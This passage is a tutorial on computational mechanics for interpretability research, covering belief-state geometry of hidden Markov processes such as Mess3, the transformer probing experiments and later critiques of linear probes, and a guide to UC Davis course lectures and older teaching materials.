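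An observer of the Simple Nonunifilar Source keeps a count of the 1s since the last 0. The observer loses information only when a 0 resets the count, which erases 2.71 bits on average. One symbol in four is a 0, so the average loss is 2.71/4 = 0.678 bits per symbol, the same as the entropy rate.

Mess3's updates can't discard enough information. Its transition matrices are invertible, so the new belief and the last symbol together determine the old belief, and an update can lose only the information about which symbol occurred. Every belief after an A gives state 1 a probability of at least 0.374, and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. No belief can meet all three conditions, because the probabilities would sum to more than 1. At most two symbols could therefore have led to any given belief, so an update discards at most 1 bit.

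The entropy rate is higher than that, because even an observer who knew the hidden state would face probabilities of 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375 for the next symbol, which give an entropy of 1.001 bits. An observer who sees only the symbols is less certain. A finite statistical complexity C_μ would require each update to discard more information than it can, so C_μ must be infinite.

The statistical complexity is infinite for all such processes, so it can't distinguish them. Jurgens and Crutchfield instead measure how quickly it diverges. They divide the simplex into small cells and record only which cell the belief is in. For small cells, halving their width adds a roughly constant number of bits to the entropy of this record. That number is the **statistical complexity dimension**, and for a three-state generator it is at most 2. Their method can overestimate the dimension when the maps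 overlap, and they find some overlap across much of the range below x = 0.15. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) develops the theory further.

The complexity is infinite only for an observer that tracks beliefs with perfect precision. Two numbers specify a Mess3 belief, since the third follows from them, and small errors in those numbers do little harm. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) show that when an observer groups beliefs into cells, the predictive information it loses shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the cells' width. A network with a few continuous activations can therefore come very close to the ideal observer.

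### Generating the beliefs

The following pseudocode adapts the procedure of Jurgens and Crutchfield:

```
pi = solution of pi = pi T, scaled to add up to 1
beliefs  = [pi]
frontier = [pi]
moves    = []

repeat max_depth times:
    next_frontier = []
    for eta in frontier:
        for x in symbols:
            row = eta * T[x]              # row times matrix
            p = sum(row)
            if p > 0:
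                new = row / p
                if new is within 1e-9 of some b in beliefs:
                    new = b
                else:
                    add new to beliefs and next_frontier
                add (eta, x, p, new) to moves
    if next_frontier is empty: stop
    frontier = next_frontier
```

For the Even Process, the program finds four beliefs and stops. For Mess3 it would never stop, so it needs the depth limit. The number of beliefs triples with each extra symbol, and a depth of ten, the context length in the experiments of Shai and colleagues, gives 88,573. One picture in Marzen and Crutchfield's paper contains 21,523,360 beliefs, the number of words of up to 15 symbols. For large depths, skipping the comparison with earlier beliefs makes the program faster.

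The other common method is to generate one long sequence and plot the belief after each symbol, leaving out the early ones. Jurgens and Crutchfield plot 100,000 beliefs this way and discard the first half. The two methods produce pictures of different density because the program above plots one point per word, however rare the word is, whereas a long sequence puts points in each region as often as an observer would visit it.

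### Predictive vectors that aren't probabilities

Recent papers often use generalised hidden Markov models (GHMMs). A GHMM has a starting row and a matrix T(x) for each symbol x. The formulas for word probabilities and updates are the same, except that the column of ones is replaced by the column that the summed matrix T leaves unchanged. Entries can be negative or greater than 1, as long as word probabilities are consistent and never negative. The updated row is then no longer a list of probabilities over hidden states, so these papers call it a **predictive vector**. It still determines the probability of every future word, and the geometry has the same meaning.

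Researchers use GHMMs because some processes have a small GHMM but no finite HMM. Riechers and colleagues study two such processes, both with three-dimensional GHMMs. The Bloch Walk has four symbols, and a single quantum bit can generate it. Its predictive vectors lie in a disc instead of a triangle. The Moon process has neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum generator. Probabilities over a finite set of hidden states can't give researchers an exact target to look for in a network trained on these processes, but predictive vectors can. GHMMs also let researchers remove directions that make no difference to the future, so that different vectors always imply different forecasts. For the Sierpinski machine, removing them collapses the whole fractal to a single point.

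### Reading and exercises

The third section of *Divergent Predictive States* is the best written source on how to construct the MSP. Newcomers can leave its later material on Lyapunov exponents until they need it.

1. How many belief states does the Golden Mean Process have, starting from π? (Three, because the first symbol reveals the state.)
2. The café's new barista sees only whether each drink is paid or free, and starts with all six stamp counts equally likely. How many beliefs can she have? (Eleven. Six are certain and five are not.)
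3. An observer of the Simple Nonunifilar Source starts from π and sees 1101. Find her belief after each symbol. ((1/3, 2/3), (1/4, 3/4), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).)
4. Find the Mess3 belief after ABA. (About (0.860, 0.119, 0.020).)
5. Set x = 1/3 in Mess3 and keep α = 0.85. How many beliefs can an observer have after the first symbol, and how many causal states are there? (Three and one. The last symbol still reveals something about the present state, but nothing about the future.)
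6. Run the program on Mess3 to a depth of eight and colour each belief by its last symbol. (The 9,841 points form three distorted copies of the whole figure, which overlap. The starting belief has no last symbol and lies in the middle gap.)

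## The transformer experiment and the papers that follow it

A researcher can calculate the beliefs in a process's mixed-state presentation (MSP) from its matrices before training a network, then look for those beliefs inside the trained network. Shai and colleagues did this in 2024 with small transformers. Their experiment uses ideas from the last four sections, and a newcomer can repeat it on modest hardware. Later papers have extended the experiment and found a weakness in its probe, so it is best treated as a starting point.

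### The 2024 experiment

The main experiment used Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states form a fractal. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, and its residual stream held 64 numbers per position. Training ran for a million steps, each on 64 newly generated sequences of ten symbols, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The network received only the symbols, never the hidden states or the matrices.

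After training, the researchers ran every possible input through the network and recorded the residual stream after the last layer. They calculated the exact belief b for each input and fitted a single linear regression to all of them:

**b ≈ Wa + c**

Here a is the list of 64 activations, W is a matrix with three rows and 64 columns, and c is a list of three constants. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal when plotted in the triangle. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is certainty.

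A regression with 64 input variables might be flexible enough to fit a fractal to any data. To check, Shai and colleagues fitted it to a random 20% of the sequences and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the target fractal but broke its connection to them. The regression then placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was blurred earlier in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

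Mess3 can't show whether a network represents more than its next forecast, so Shai and colleagues also used a process called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. The generator has five hidden states, and an observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can reach 36 different beliefs about the current state. Many of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit.

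For RRXOR, the regression failed on every individual layer, including the last, but succeeded on the concatenated activations from all layers. The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of beliefs as the network represented them. The true distances between beliefs explained most of the variation in these measured distances (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-bit forecasts explained much less (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only later, even though its last layer didn't need them.

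Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that a participant in a 2024 hackathon built by setting the weights by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but no linear probe can recover the beliefs from it. A network can therefore do the task without the linear representation that training produced.

### Repeating it as a first project

The public code for the paper includes trained networks and two notebooks that redraw the main figures, so a learner can begin by probing a trained network. Training one from scratch takes little compute. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* repeats the Mess3 design with about 142,000 parameters, and ten million steps took 3.7 hours on a small allocation of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, the original experiment's million steps would take about 22 minutes.

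1. Simulate Mess3 from the matrices in the previous section, drawing the first hidden state from π. Compare the frequencies of short words with the word formula, which catches most coding errors.

2. Train the transformer and record its loss separately at each position. The lowest possible expected loss is 0.858 nats after one symbol and 0.813 after two. If the loss stays well above these values, the network needs more training. If it is clearly below them on fresh sequences, the code probably lets the network see the answer.

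3. Calculate the exact belief for all 88,572 sequences of one to ten symbols. Pair the activations at position n with the belief that already includes symbol n.

4. Split the sequences into two parts, then fit the probe on one and test it on the other. This rules out a probe that has merely memorised its examples. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so ABBA and ABBC produce identical activations at their first three positions. A random split of all the recorded positions would put copies of the same activation in both parts, so it's safer to keep each distinct beginning once.

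5. Fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design. This shows how much of the result comes from the tokens and the architecture alone.

6. Fit a probe to the next-token probabilities and compare it with the belief probe. Where the belief probe finds more, the network represents more than its next forecast.

A probe may score surprisingly well even on an untrained network. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly over earlier positions, so the activations contain a rough average of the past tokens, which is informative for many processes. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* used an untrained transformer as a control in tests on hidden Markov models. When the symbols revealed the hidden state easily, the untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions between states as the trained one. The trained transformer was clearly better only when the symbols were more ambiguous.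 A high probe score therefore means little until the learner subtracts the untrained network's score.

The last comparison can't distinguish beliefs from forecasts on Mess3, because a linear probe will get the same R² for both. The learner can make it informative by running the same code on RRXOR and probing all layers together. Probing all layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, so the untrained control matters even more there.

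None of these checks rules out the possibility that the network has memorised a forecast for each sequence. Mess3 has only 59,049 sequences of length ten, and the network trains on 64 million, so its training data will include all but the rarest, even if they are held out from the probe. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) identifies this as a gap in the earlier belief-state studies. A more ambitious version of the project would exclude some sequences from the network's training data.

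*Structure and Scale* trained sixteen networks ten times as long as the original, and their probe error kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of steps. One network continued to a hundred times the original length, and its probe error stopped falling, rose a little and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute Mess3's beliefs exactly, so the network may be settling on an arrangement close to the ideal one but not identical to it.

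### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs can be read from the activations, but they did not test whether the network relies on them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the original Mess3 network. They changed its activations so that the probe's reading moved from a belief near one corner of the triangle to each of 496 other beliefs. If the network uses the representation that the probe reads, its next-symbol probabilities should change to match each new belief.

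They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As a benchmark they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which searches directly for activation directions that have the right effect on the output when changed.

| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after intervening | Variance of activations along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
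| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The ordinary probe read the beliefs best, yet moving the activations along its directions barely changed the output. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations (the uncorrelated directions in which they vary), the weight is

**w = cov / (var + λ/n)**

where cov is the covariance with the belief, var is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. In an ordinary regression λ is zero. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight, even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

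Testing on held-out data doesn't reliably expose the problem. Emneby and colleagues used every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so they had no sampling noise. They advise choosing λ by the results of interventions instead of by how well the probe reads beliefs. A learner can add this to the project as a seventh step.

The criticism applies more to the probe than to the original claim. The same network contains a plane, found by both ridge regression and DAS, where moving the activations changes the output as expected from the change in belief. But some of the fine detail in the published fractal may come from directions with almost no influence on the output. The intervention was also made just before the network's final step, on a process whose beliefs and forecasts determine each other, so it can't distinguish a network that uses beliefs from one that only stores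 its next forecast there.

Mohammadpour and Franke designed a test that can separate the two. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens: a positive or negative cause and two effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. The tokens come in random order, so a network sometimes has to infer the cause from its effects. Three sets of tokens have different matching probabilities, and for one set the network never trained on predicting the cause after both effects.

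Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If an effect matches its cause 80% of the time, one positive effect makes a positive cause four times as likely as a negative one. Two positive effects make it sixteen times as likely, which doubles the log-odds. The researchers trained 45 networks with 4,051 parameters each. In the case left out of training, the networks predicted in the right direction, but their log-odds after two matching effects were less than double those after one.

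They then pushed the activations along the direction that represented the belief about the cause. The forecasts for the cause and the remaining effect both shifted, in the relation that Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence that the network uses this belief than a shift in a single forecast would be. After attention, the network stores only whether the evidence is positive, negative or balanced, not the exact belief. Its final normalisation step scales the answer up when there are two effects.

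Another way to test for memorisation is to run a model on longer sequences than it was trained on. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a 2.68-million-parameter transformer trained to infer the hidden state of an HMM over 20 steps. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, matched the exact value to within 0.000075 bits on average, and it stayed close when the researchers ran the model to 50 steps. A table of memorised sequences wouldn't cover the extra steps. Matching entropy is only a partial check, though, because two different beliefs can have the same entropy.

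### How attention approximates the update

The exact update works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but attention collects information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what a single attention layer can do instead. They trained one-layer transformers on many members of the Mess3 family and examined the residual stream before and after the multilayer perceptron.

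Their answer is that attention treats each past symbol as separate evidence and adds up the corrections:

**r = π + Σ (b_s T^(d−s) − π)**

Here d is the current position, and the sum runs over every position s up to d. The vector b_s is the belief an observer would hold after seeing only the symbol at s. Multiplying it by the transition matrix T once for each later step accounts for the moves the machine may have made since.

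One of the paper's examples uses α = 0.6 and x = 0.15. Observing a single A changes the belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). In Mess3, each step multiplies a correction like this by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here. To approximate the belief after AB, we add the full correction for B and 0.55 of the correction for A to the uniform belief, which gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). This is quite close to the exact belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

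The formula predicts that attention to a symbol n places back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)^n, and the trained networks showed this pattern. It also predicts the shape of the activations just after attention, a fractal that differs from the belief fractal. The multilayer perceptron then reshapes it into nearly the belief fractal. Probing a one-layer model between attention and the multilayer perceptron should therefore reveal the constrained beliefs.

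If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the machine always leaves its current state, so an A makes state 1 more likely now but less likely one step later. The correction has to change sign at every step. A single attention head can't do this because attention weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks learned a distorted geometry in these cases. Two-head networks learned the predicted geometry, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

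This is a good second project. Training takes about 15 million tokens, compared with 640 million in the 2024 experiment. The extra background needed is how an attention head separates which positions it attends to from what it copies, and eigenvalues, since 1 − 3x is the eigenvalue of T that sets the rate of forgetting. A learner who codes the formula from the paper's main text will get a different b_s from Bayes' rule, because the main text normalises each row of the symbol's matrix separately. The appendix has the correct version. For Mess3 the two corrections differ only in size, so the shapes look the same.

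The theory fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, but the 2024 experiment used 0.85. At that setting the formula gives state 1 a value of 1.29 after AA, which can't be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues also found that the token embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from their prediction, and they could not explain why. They leave open how the computation is divided among several layers.

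*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer's predictions without using belief states. A small transformer trained on one fixed HMM almost exactly matched the best predictor that puts weights on the last eight observations. This description is close to the belief-state account, because a constrained belief update is also a weighted sum over past symbols. Experiments on Mess3 can hardly distinguish a finite window from a full update, since an observer of Mess3 forgets its earlier beliefs within a few symbols. The Even Process would be a harder test, because no finite window predicts it perfectly.

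### Several processes at once

Real text depends on many things at once, such as topic and grammar. *Transformers learn factored representations* tests whether a network tracks such factors separately. It runs five small processes side by side, three from the Mess3 family and two Bloch Walks, and combines their outputs at each step into one token. The vocabulary has 433 tokens, including the start marker, and nothing about a token reveals that it has five parts.

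An observer could hold a joint belief over all 3^5 = 243 combinations of the five hidden states, which varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, the observer can instead keep five separate beliefs, each varying in two dimensions, for ten in total. The reader needs to know the tensor product, which builds the joint belief from the separate ones by multiplying their entries, and the generalised hidden Markov models (GHMMs) behind the Bloch Walk.

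The researchers counted how many dimensions they needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations. The number began at about 100 and settled at 11. By the same measure, the joint belief would need 135 dimensions, and the five separate beliefs would need 10 together. Linear probes recovered all five geometries, which lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Networks with a residual stream wide enough for the full joint belief still learned the smaller representation.

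The authors replaced some tokens with random ones to test whether networks tend to use separate beliefs even when these are inaccurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so her beliefs about the five processes become linked, and treating them separately loses information. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. Under heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

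Part of this preference may come from the output step, because the log-probability of a combined token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its independent parts, and a transformer's last layer is well suited to adding. The experiments can't settle this, because in all of them the belief about each process and the prediction of its next output determine each other. Repeating them with RRXOR-like processes would show whether networks also separate information that they don't need yet.

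Riechers and colleagues found the predicted GHMM geometry in recurrent networks, including LSTMs, as well as in transformers. The factored result was less clear in recurrent networks. They contained all five beliefs, but in larger networks the activations spread more gradually over many dimensions, without a clear stop at ten. The authors have published their code and full settings.

### Tests closer to natural language

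In ordinary text nobody knows the hidden states, so there is no exact belief to compare with a probe's output. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoids this problem by adding a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the variable keeps its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea nudged its activations in a direction that depended on the current state. The eight directions came from a sparse autoencoder and were unrelated to one another.

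A second transformer, with 110 million parameters, then trained from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. Jerpelea could compute the probability of every token under each of the eight states, and from these the exact beliefs of an ideal observer. A ridge probe on the best layer of the trained model recovered those beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state the probe rated most likely was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

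In one control, the hidden variable stayed put as often as in the ring documents but could jump to any of the other seven states when it moved. A model trained on that text still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the 0.49 comes from recognising the eight states and learning that they persist. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to learning which states are neighbours. The two models did equally well on passages before the first change of state, where information about neighbours doesn't help.

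Jerpelea also asked whether the states themselves, as distinct from the beliefs, form a ring inside the model. Averaging the activations for each state gave eight points. In one plane they followed the order of the ring, which fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders. The circle explained only 38% of the variation between the points, and no experiment tested whether it affects the model's output. Jerpelea notes that the study used one kind of hidden variable and one teacher model. It shows that a transformer can pick up such a variable from text that contains one, but ordinary language may not contain any.

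*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an existing model, without first training it on a known process. The method groups the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer by their directions, then looks for groups whose combined activity fills a simplex. It found 13 candidates, 11 triangles and two tetrahedra. On a toy network trained on five known processes, the same method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

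A triangle alone proves little, because several unrelated features could cover it between them. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both. For comparison, Levinson built groups from randomly chosen features. Only three looked enough like a simplex to test, and none passed, though one table's caption wrongly mentions one that did. With so few comparison groups, this is weak evidence. If five of all 16 groups had passed by luck, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the random groups was among them.

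The prediction and intervention results agree for one candidate, 768_596. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person, though the second-person corner was hard to recognise in the text. Position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature, but only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be a real mixture of possibilities, the best single feature predicted better. Pushing the activations towards a corner often produced text of the matching kind. This intervention scored 0.419, the highest of any group, but one random group scored 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and notes that they come from one layer of one model.

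Both papers assume some familiarity with sparse autoencoders. Levinson's also uses archetypal analysis, which describes each data point as a mixture of a few extreme points. The code for the search is public, and the toy network is easier to start with because the right answer is known.

### What this means for large models

The small experiments give good evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce belief-like representations, and that these can affect the output. Applying the theory to a large language model is harder because the model would have to compress its beliefs to fit them into the residual stream. Storing separate beliefs about independent parts would take much less space, but nobody has shown that text divides into such parts or that large models represent it that way.

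The warning about probes also applies to a larger model. Emneby and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of famous people. Intervening with an ordinary regression probe had no more effect than doing nothing, while the ridge probe and DAS roughly halved the error. Birth year isn't a belief about a hidden process, but researchers use the same kind of probe for both.

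Large models also contain meaningful geometry that other lines of research explain without belief states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop. When the researchers moved the model's activations around the loop, its answers passed through the days in order. Moving them in a straight line made the answers jump between days that aren't neighbours. This shows that shape can matter for behaviour, and that a straight-line intervention may fail because it takes the activations outside the region the model normally uses. The experiment doesn't test the theory, because the researchers did not derive the loop from a process with known hidden states.

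For now, the theory is more useful for suggesting what to look for in a large model than for reading its beliefs. Levinson argues that progress depends on building datasets of natural text in which the hidden state can be labelled reliably. Planted variables are the nearest substitute. An obvious next experiment with Jerpelea's design is to change the model's belief about the planted state and check whether its predictions change as the ideal observer's would.

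## University courses, lecture notes and foundational papers

Almost all the teaching material on computational mechanics is older than the field's use on neural networks. Physicists and statisticians wrote it for students who wanted to understand chaos, magnets or time series. Much of it is clear and most is free, but an interpretability researcher who reads it from the beginning will spend weeks on subjects that the transformer experiments never use.

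### The UC Davis course

The fullest treatment is a two-quarter graduate course that Crutchfield teaches at the University of California, Davis. Physics 256A, *Physics of Information*, runs in winter and Physics 256B, *Physics of Computation*, in spring. Crutchfield expects students to know differential equations, applied linear algebra and probability at about an advanced undergraduate level, though readers who skip the lectures on dynamics can manage without differential equations. For readers weak in probability, UC Davis' *Supplemental Reading for Physics of Information and Computation* suggests a six-page review from a textbook by Barber, then Grinstead and Snell's *Introduction to Probability*, which is free.

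Students in this "flipped" course watch the lectures and do the labs online, and use the scheduled hours for problems and discussion. This suits outsiders, because UC Davis' *Roadmap for Physics of Information and Physics of Computation*, last updated for 2025, links to slides and video for nearly every lecture. It lists 37 lectures, an afterword, 14 homework assignments, two take-home exams and a project.

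Twelve of the 37 lectures are enough to reach belief states:

| Lectures | Subject | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Chaos, bifurcations, pattern formation | Skip |
| 11 | Stochastic processes and hidden Markov models | Watch |
| 12–13 | Turning continuous measurements into symbols | Skip |
| 14, 16, 17 | Entropy, entropy rate, excess entropy | Watch |
| 15, 18–20 | Coding and channels, transient information, finer information measures | Leave for later |
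| 22–25 | Causal states, reconstruction, optimality, statistical complexity | Watch |
| 26 | Information diagrams | Watch if the diagrams in 27 are unclear |
| 27–28 | Mixed states | Watch |
| 29–34 | Reverse machines, length scales, inference from data | Leave for later |
| Two by Alexandra Jurgens | ε-machines with infinitely many states | Watch |
| One by Paul Riechers | Eigenvalues and the structure of inference | Leave for later |

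Lectures 1 and 21 are overviews. Lectures 12 and 13 matter to a physicist who has to choose where to divide a continuous signal into symbols, but a language model's tokens are already symbols. A reader who has done the exercises in the earlier sections could start at lecture 27 and go back only when something is unfamiliar.

Lectures 27 and 28 are easy to miss because they are titled "States of States of Knowledge", and only the accompanying lab, "Mixed State Presentations", uses the usual term. The assigned papers are about information diagrams and the direction of time. UC Davis' *Computational Mechanics Reader*, the course's collection of articles, contains Crutchfield's notes "Mixed States of Hidden Markov Processes and Their Presentations: What and how to calculate". Judging by their title, these notes are the closest match to what an interpretability researcher needs, but the roadmap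 doesn't assign them to any lecture.

Jurgens's two lectures come next, because a process such as Mess3 has infinitely many belief states. The reading is her paper with Crutchfield on the entropy rate of hidden Markov processes, the first of their three on the subject. In *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024), Grassberger argues that the first two papers confuse open sets with their closures, and that this makes many of the statistical complexity dimensions in the second paper wrong, along with the calculations in the third. In the Sierpinski example, the three half-size triangles share no points if they are open, meaning that they leave out their edges, but their closures include the edges and touch at the corners.

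The published dimensions are therefore best treated as disputed. This objection does not affect the belief update, which is only Bayes' rule, or the finite examples that a learner can check by hand. To compare a network with a predicted dimension, it is better to generate the set of beliefs and measure its dimension directly.

Riechers's lecture comes with three labs on eigenvalues. It is worth watching after the experiments with one-layer transformers, in which an eigenvalue of the transition matrix determined how fast attention decreased with distance.

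Older syllabuses for both quarters are still online and can confuse people, because their lecture numbers differ from the roadmap's. In *Physics of Computation*, Crutchfield puts mixed states in lecture 26, taught by Chris Ellison, and assigns two papers by abbreviations (SON and OCI) that the current reader doesn't explain. The old winter syllabus ends with two lectures, missing from the new version, on rate-distortion theory, which concerns how much accuracy one must give up to store less information. That topic is closer to the problem of a large model that must compress its beliefs than anything in the first ten lectures. A learner can still use the assigned reading, chapter 10 of Cover and Thomas.

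A newcomer can skip the spring quarter's two lectures on reverse machines, because none of the transformer experiments in the previous section uses these machines.

### Labs and software

The labs would be the best part of the course for someone learning alone, but outsiders can't easily get them. According to UC Davis' *Physics of Information and Physics of Computation*, the labs and homework are Python Jupyter notebooks, which the university distributes each week through the online service CoCalc to enrolled students with a UC Davis email address. The labs also include the Python programs that students need for the homework.

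The same restriction affects CMPy, the group's own Python package for computational mechanics. In *Readings, by Lecture*, Crutchfield tells students to get it through the course's cloud page, which now sends them to CoCalc. He gives a separate address for the documentation, which is of limited use without the package.

People who search for a replacement may install the wrong package. PyPI, the standard public collection of Python packages, lists *CompMech* as "Computational Mechanics in Python", but it calculates the behaviour of solid structures. *Information Theory and Optimal Prediction*, a 2018 Carnegie Mellon University lecture by Shalizi, cites LICORS and LSC, two packages for the statistics language R that estimate predictive states from data spread over space and time, such as a grid of cells that changes at each step. They don't help with a known hidden Markov model.

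None of this should hold up an interpretability project, because the belief-state program given earlier needs only NumPy. The main loss for an outsider is the homework, because working problems is how most people find out that they haven't understood a definition.

### The Santa Fe summer-school slides

Crutchfield has taught a short version of the course at a summer school run by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Its *Module:Complexity* (2011) has eight sets of slides from two days of lectures. The first day covers processes, information theory and memory, and the second covers causal states, measures of complexity and applications. The slides don't cover chaos, so they are the better choice for someone who wants an overview in a weekend. The suggested background is the first seven chapters of Cover and Thomas, but a reader who already knows entropy and conditional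 probability doesn't need all of them.

*Intrinsic Computation* (Crutchfield, 2017) covers the central ideas in one lecture. It opens with a game in which the audience sees part of a sequence, predicts the rest and then draws a machine that would produce it. The first sequence is all 1s, the second looks like coin tosses, and the third alternates. The slides then define causal states, state the optimality results and derive the bound on excess entropy. The last part covers algorithmic complexity and Maxwell's demon, which interpretability researchers can skip.

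Slides leave out what the lecturer said, and these sometimes contain errors. One late slide gives the block entropy as approximately C_μ + hL, but it should be E + hL, as on the lecture's opening graph. For the Golden Mean Process, C_μ is 0.918 bits and E is 0.252 bits.

A more serious difficulty is that the number of states depends on which pasts one groups. The Even Process has two causal states if only infinite pasts count, but four if short pasts count too, including the empty past of an observer who has seen nothing. The 2017 lecture draws an ε-machine with a start state and transient states. Its main example has two recurrent states and two transient ones, with the same probabilities as the earlier table of beliefs for the Even Process, so Crutchfield is drawing the mixed-state presentation and calling it the ε-machine.

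Travers and Crutchfield compare another pair of definitions. The "history" ε-machine starts from a process and groups its infinite pasts. The "generator" ε-machine starts from a unifilar machine in which each state implies a different distribution over futures. They prove that the two are equivalent when there are finitely many states. "The ε-machine" in a paper may therefore refer to any of three constructions. It helps to check whether the paper's machine has a start state before comparing its state count with that of one's own machine.

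### Feldman's notes

David Feldman's notes, recommended earlier for entropy, are the easiest written introduction. According to the accompanying web page, *A Brief Tutorial on Information Theory, Excess Entropy and Statistical Complexity* (2002), Feldman wrote them in July 1997 for three lectures at the Santa Fe Institute and edited them lightly in 1998 and 2002. He calls them a little rough but "mostly error-free", which is about right. They require only basic probability and logarithms, and include worked examples but no exercises.

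Feldman warns that the third chapter, 14 pages on computational mechanics, is "considerably out of date". It is still a pleasant introduction to causal states because it works through a fair coin, a constant sequence and an alternating one before giving any definition. It includes no process with hidden structure, so a reader who stops there won't have seen why anyone needs more than a table of recent symbols. Feldman also counts the start state, which gives the alternating sequence three causal states.

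He writes as a physicist, so in these notes a "spin" is a symbol and the "entropy density" is the entropy rate. Readers can skip the sections on continuous variables and thermodynamics. The first also contains a slip. It gives the condition for a variable spread evenly between 0 and b to have negative entropy as b < 0, but the correct condition is b < 1. A formula near the end, C_μ = E + Rh, is useful for checking hand calculations for processes of Markov order R in which each block of R symbols corresponds to one causal state.

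Feldman later made longer sets of slides. *Some Foundational Tools and Concepts for Complex Systems* (Feldman, 2007) has 38 pages on computational mechanics, after two parts on the theory of computation. *Introduction to Dynamical Systems and Measuring Randomness and Complexity* (Feldman, 2010) has 42 pages on it. Either suits a reader who is new to automata and wants to know where the machines come from.

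### Crutchfield's exercises

*Practical Computational Mechanics*, the 2001 talk with the Golden Mean and Even Processes as exercises, has only nine slides. Crutchfield presented the rest at the board and hoped that "some diligent soul" would write it up. The slides have no solutions, but they are the most useful of the physicists' materials for practice because they give a procedure and a list of processes to try it on.

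Crutchfield begins with a tree of all the words that occur, up to some depth D. After each short past, the learner looks at the possible continuations of length L, and he suggests setting L to half of D. Pasts with the same continuations form one state. The first pass asks only which continuations can occur, and the second also compares their probabilities. Here is the Even Process with D = 4 and L = 2:

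| Past | Possible next two symbols | Probability that the next is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1/3 |
| 0, 00 or 10 | 00, 01, 11 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 10, 11 | 0 |
| 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1/3 |

The first pass finds three states because it can't distinguish between the empty past, 1 and 11. The second pass separates 1 from the other two, giving four states, which are the four beliefs of the mixed-state presentation. Reconstruction finds them using only the probabilities of words, while the belief update uses the matrices of a known generator.

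Repeating the first pass with L = 1 is useful because it fails. The pasts 0 and 1 look alike, since either symbol can follow each of them. But appending a 1 gives 01 and 11, and of these, only 11 can be followed by a 0. The merged state is therefore not unifilar, and the learner has to look further ahead.

The other two exercises are a period-three sequence and a noisy period-two sequence. Crutchfield asks for the entropy rate, the statistical complexity and an interpretation of each state in words. People often skip the interpretation, but it is worth doing, because anyone who can say that state B of the Even Process means "an odd number of 1s so far" has understood the machine. A final slide, "The Wild Side", lists harder cases, including the "Simple Nondeterministic Source", an older name for the Simple Nonunifilar Source.

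### Shalizi's notebook and reading list

Shalizi has two notebook pages on this subject, and the newer one is the better one to read. The old page, from 1999, begins with his note that it needs rewriting "in a big way", but it is still a readable account of why a physicist might care, with almost no mathematics.

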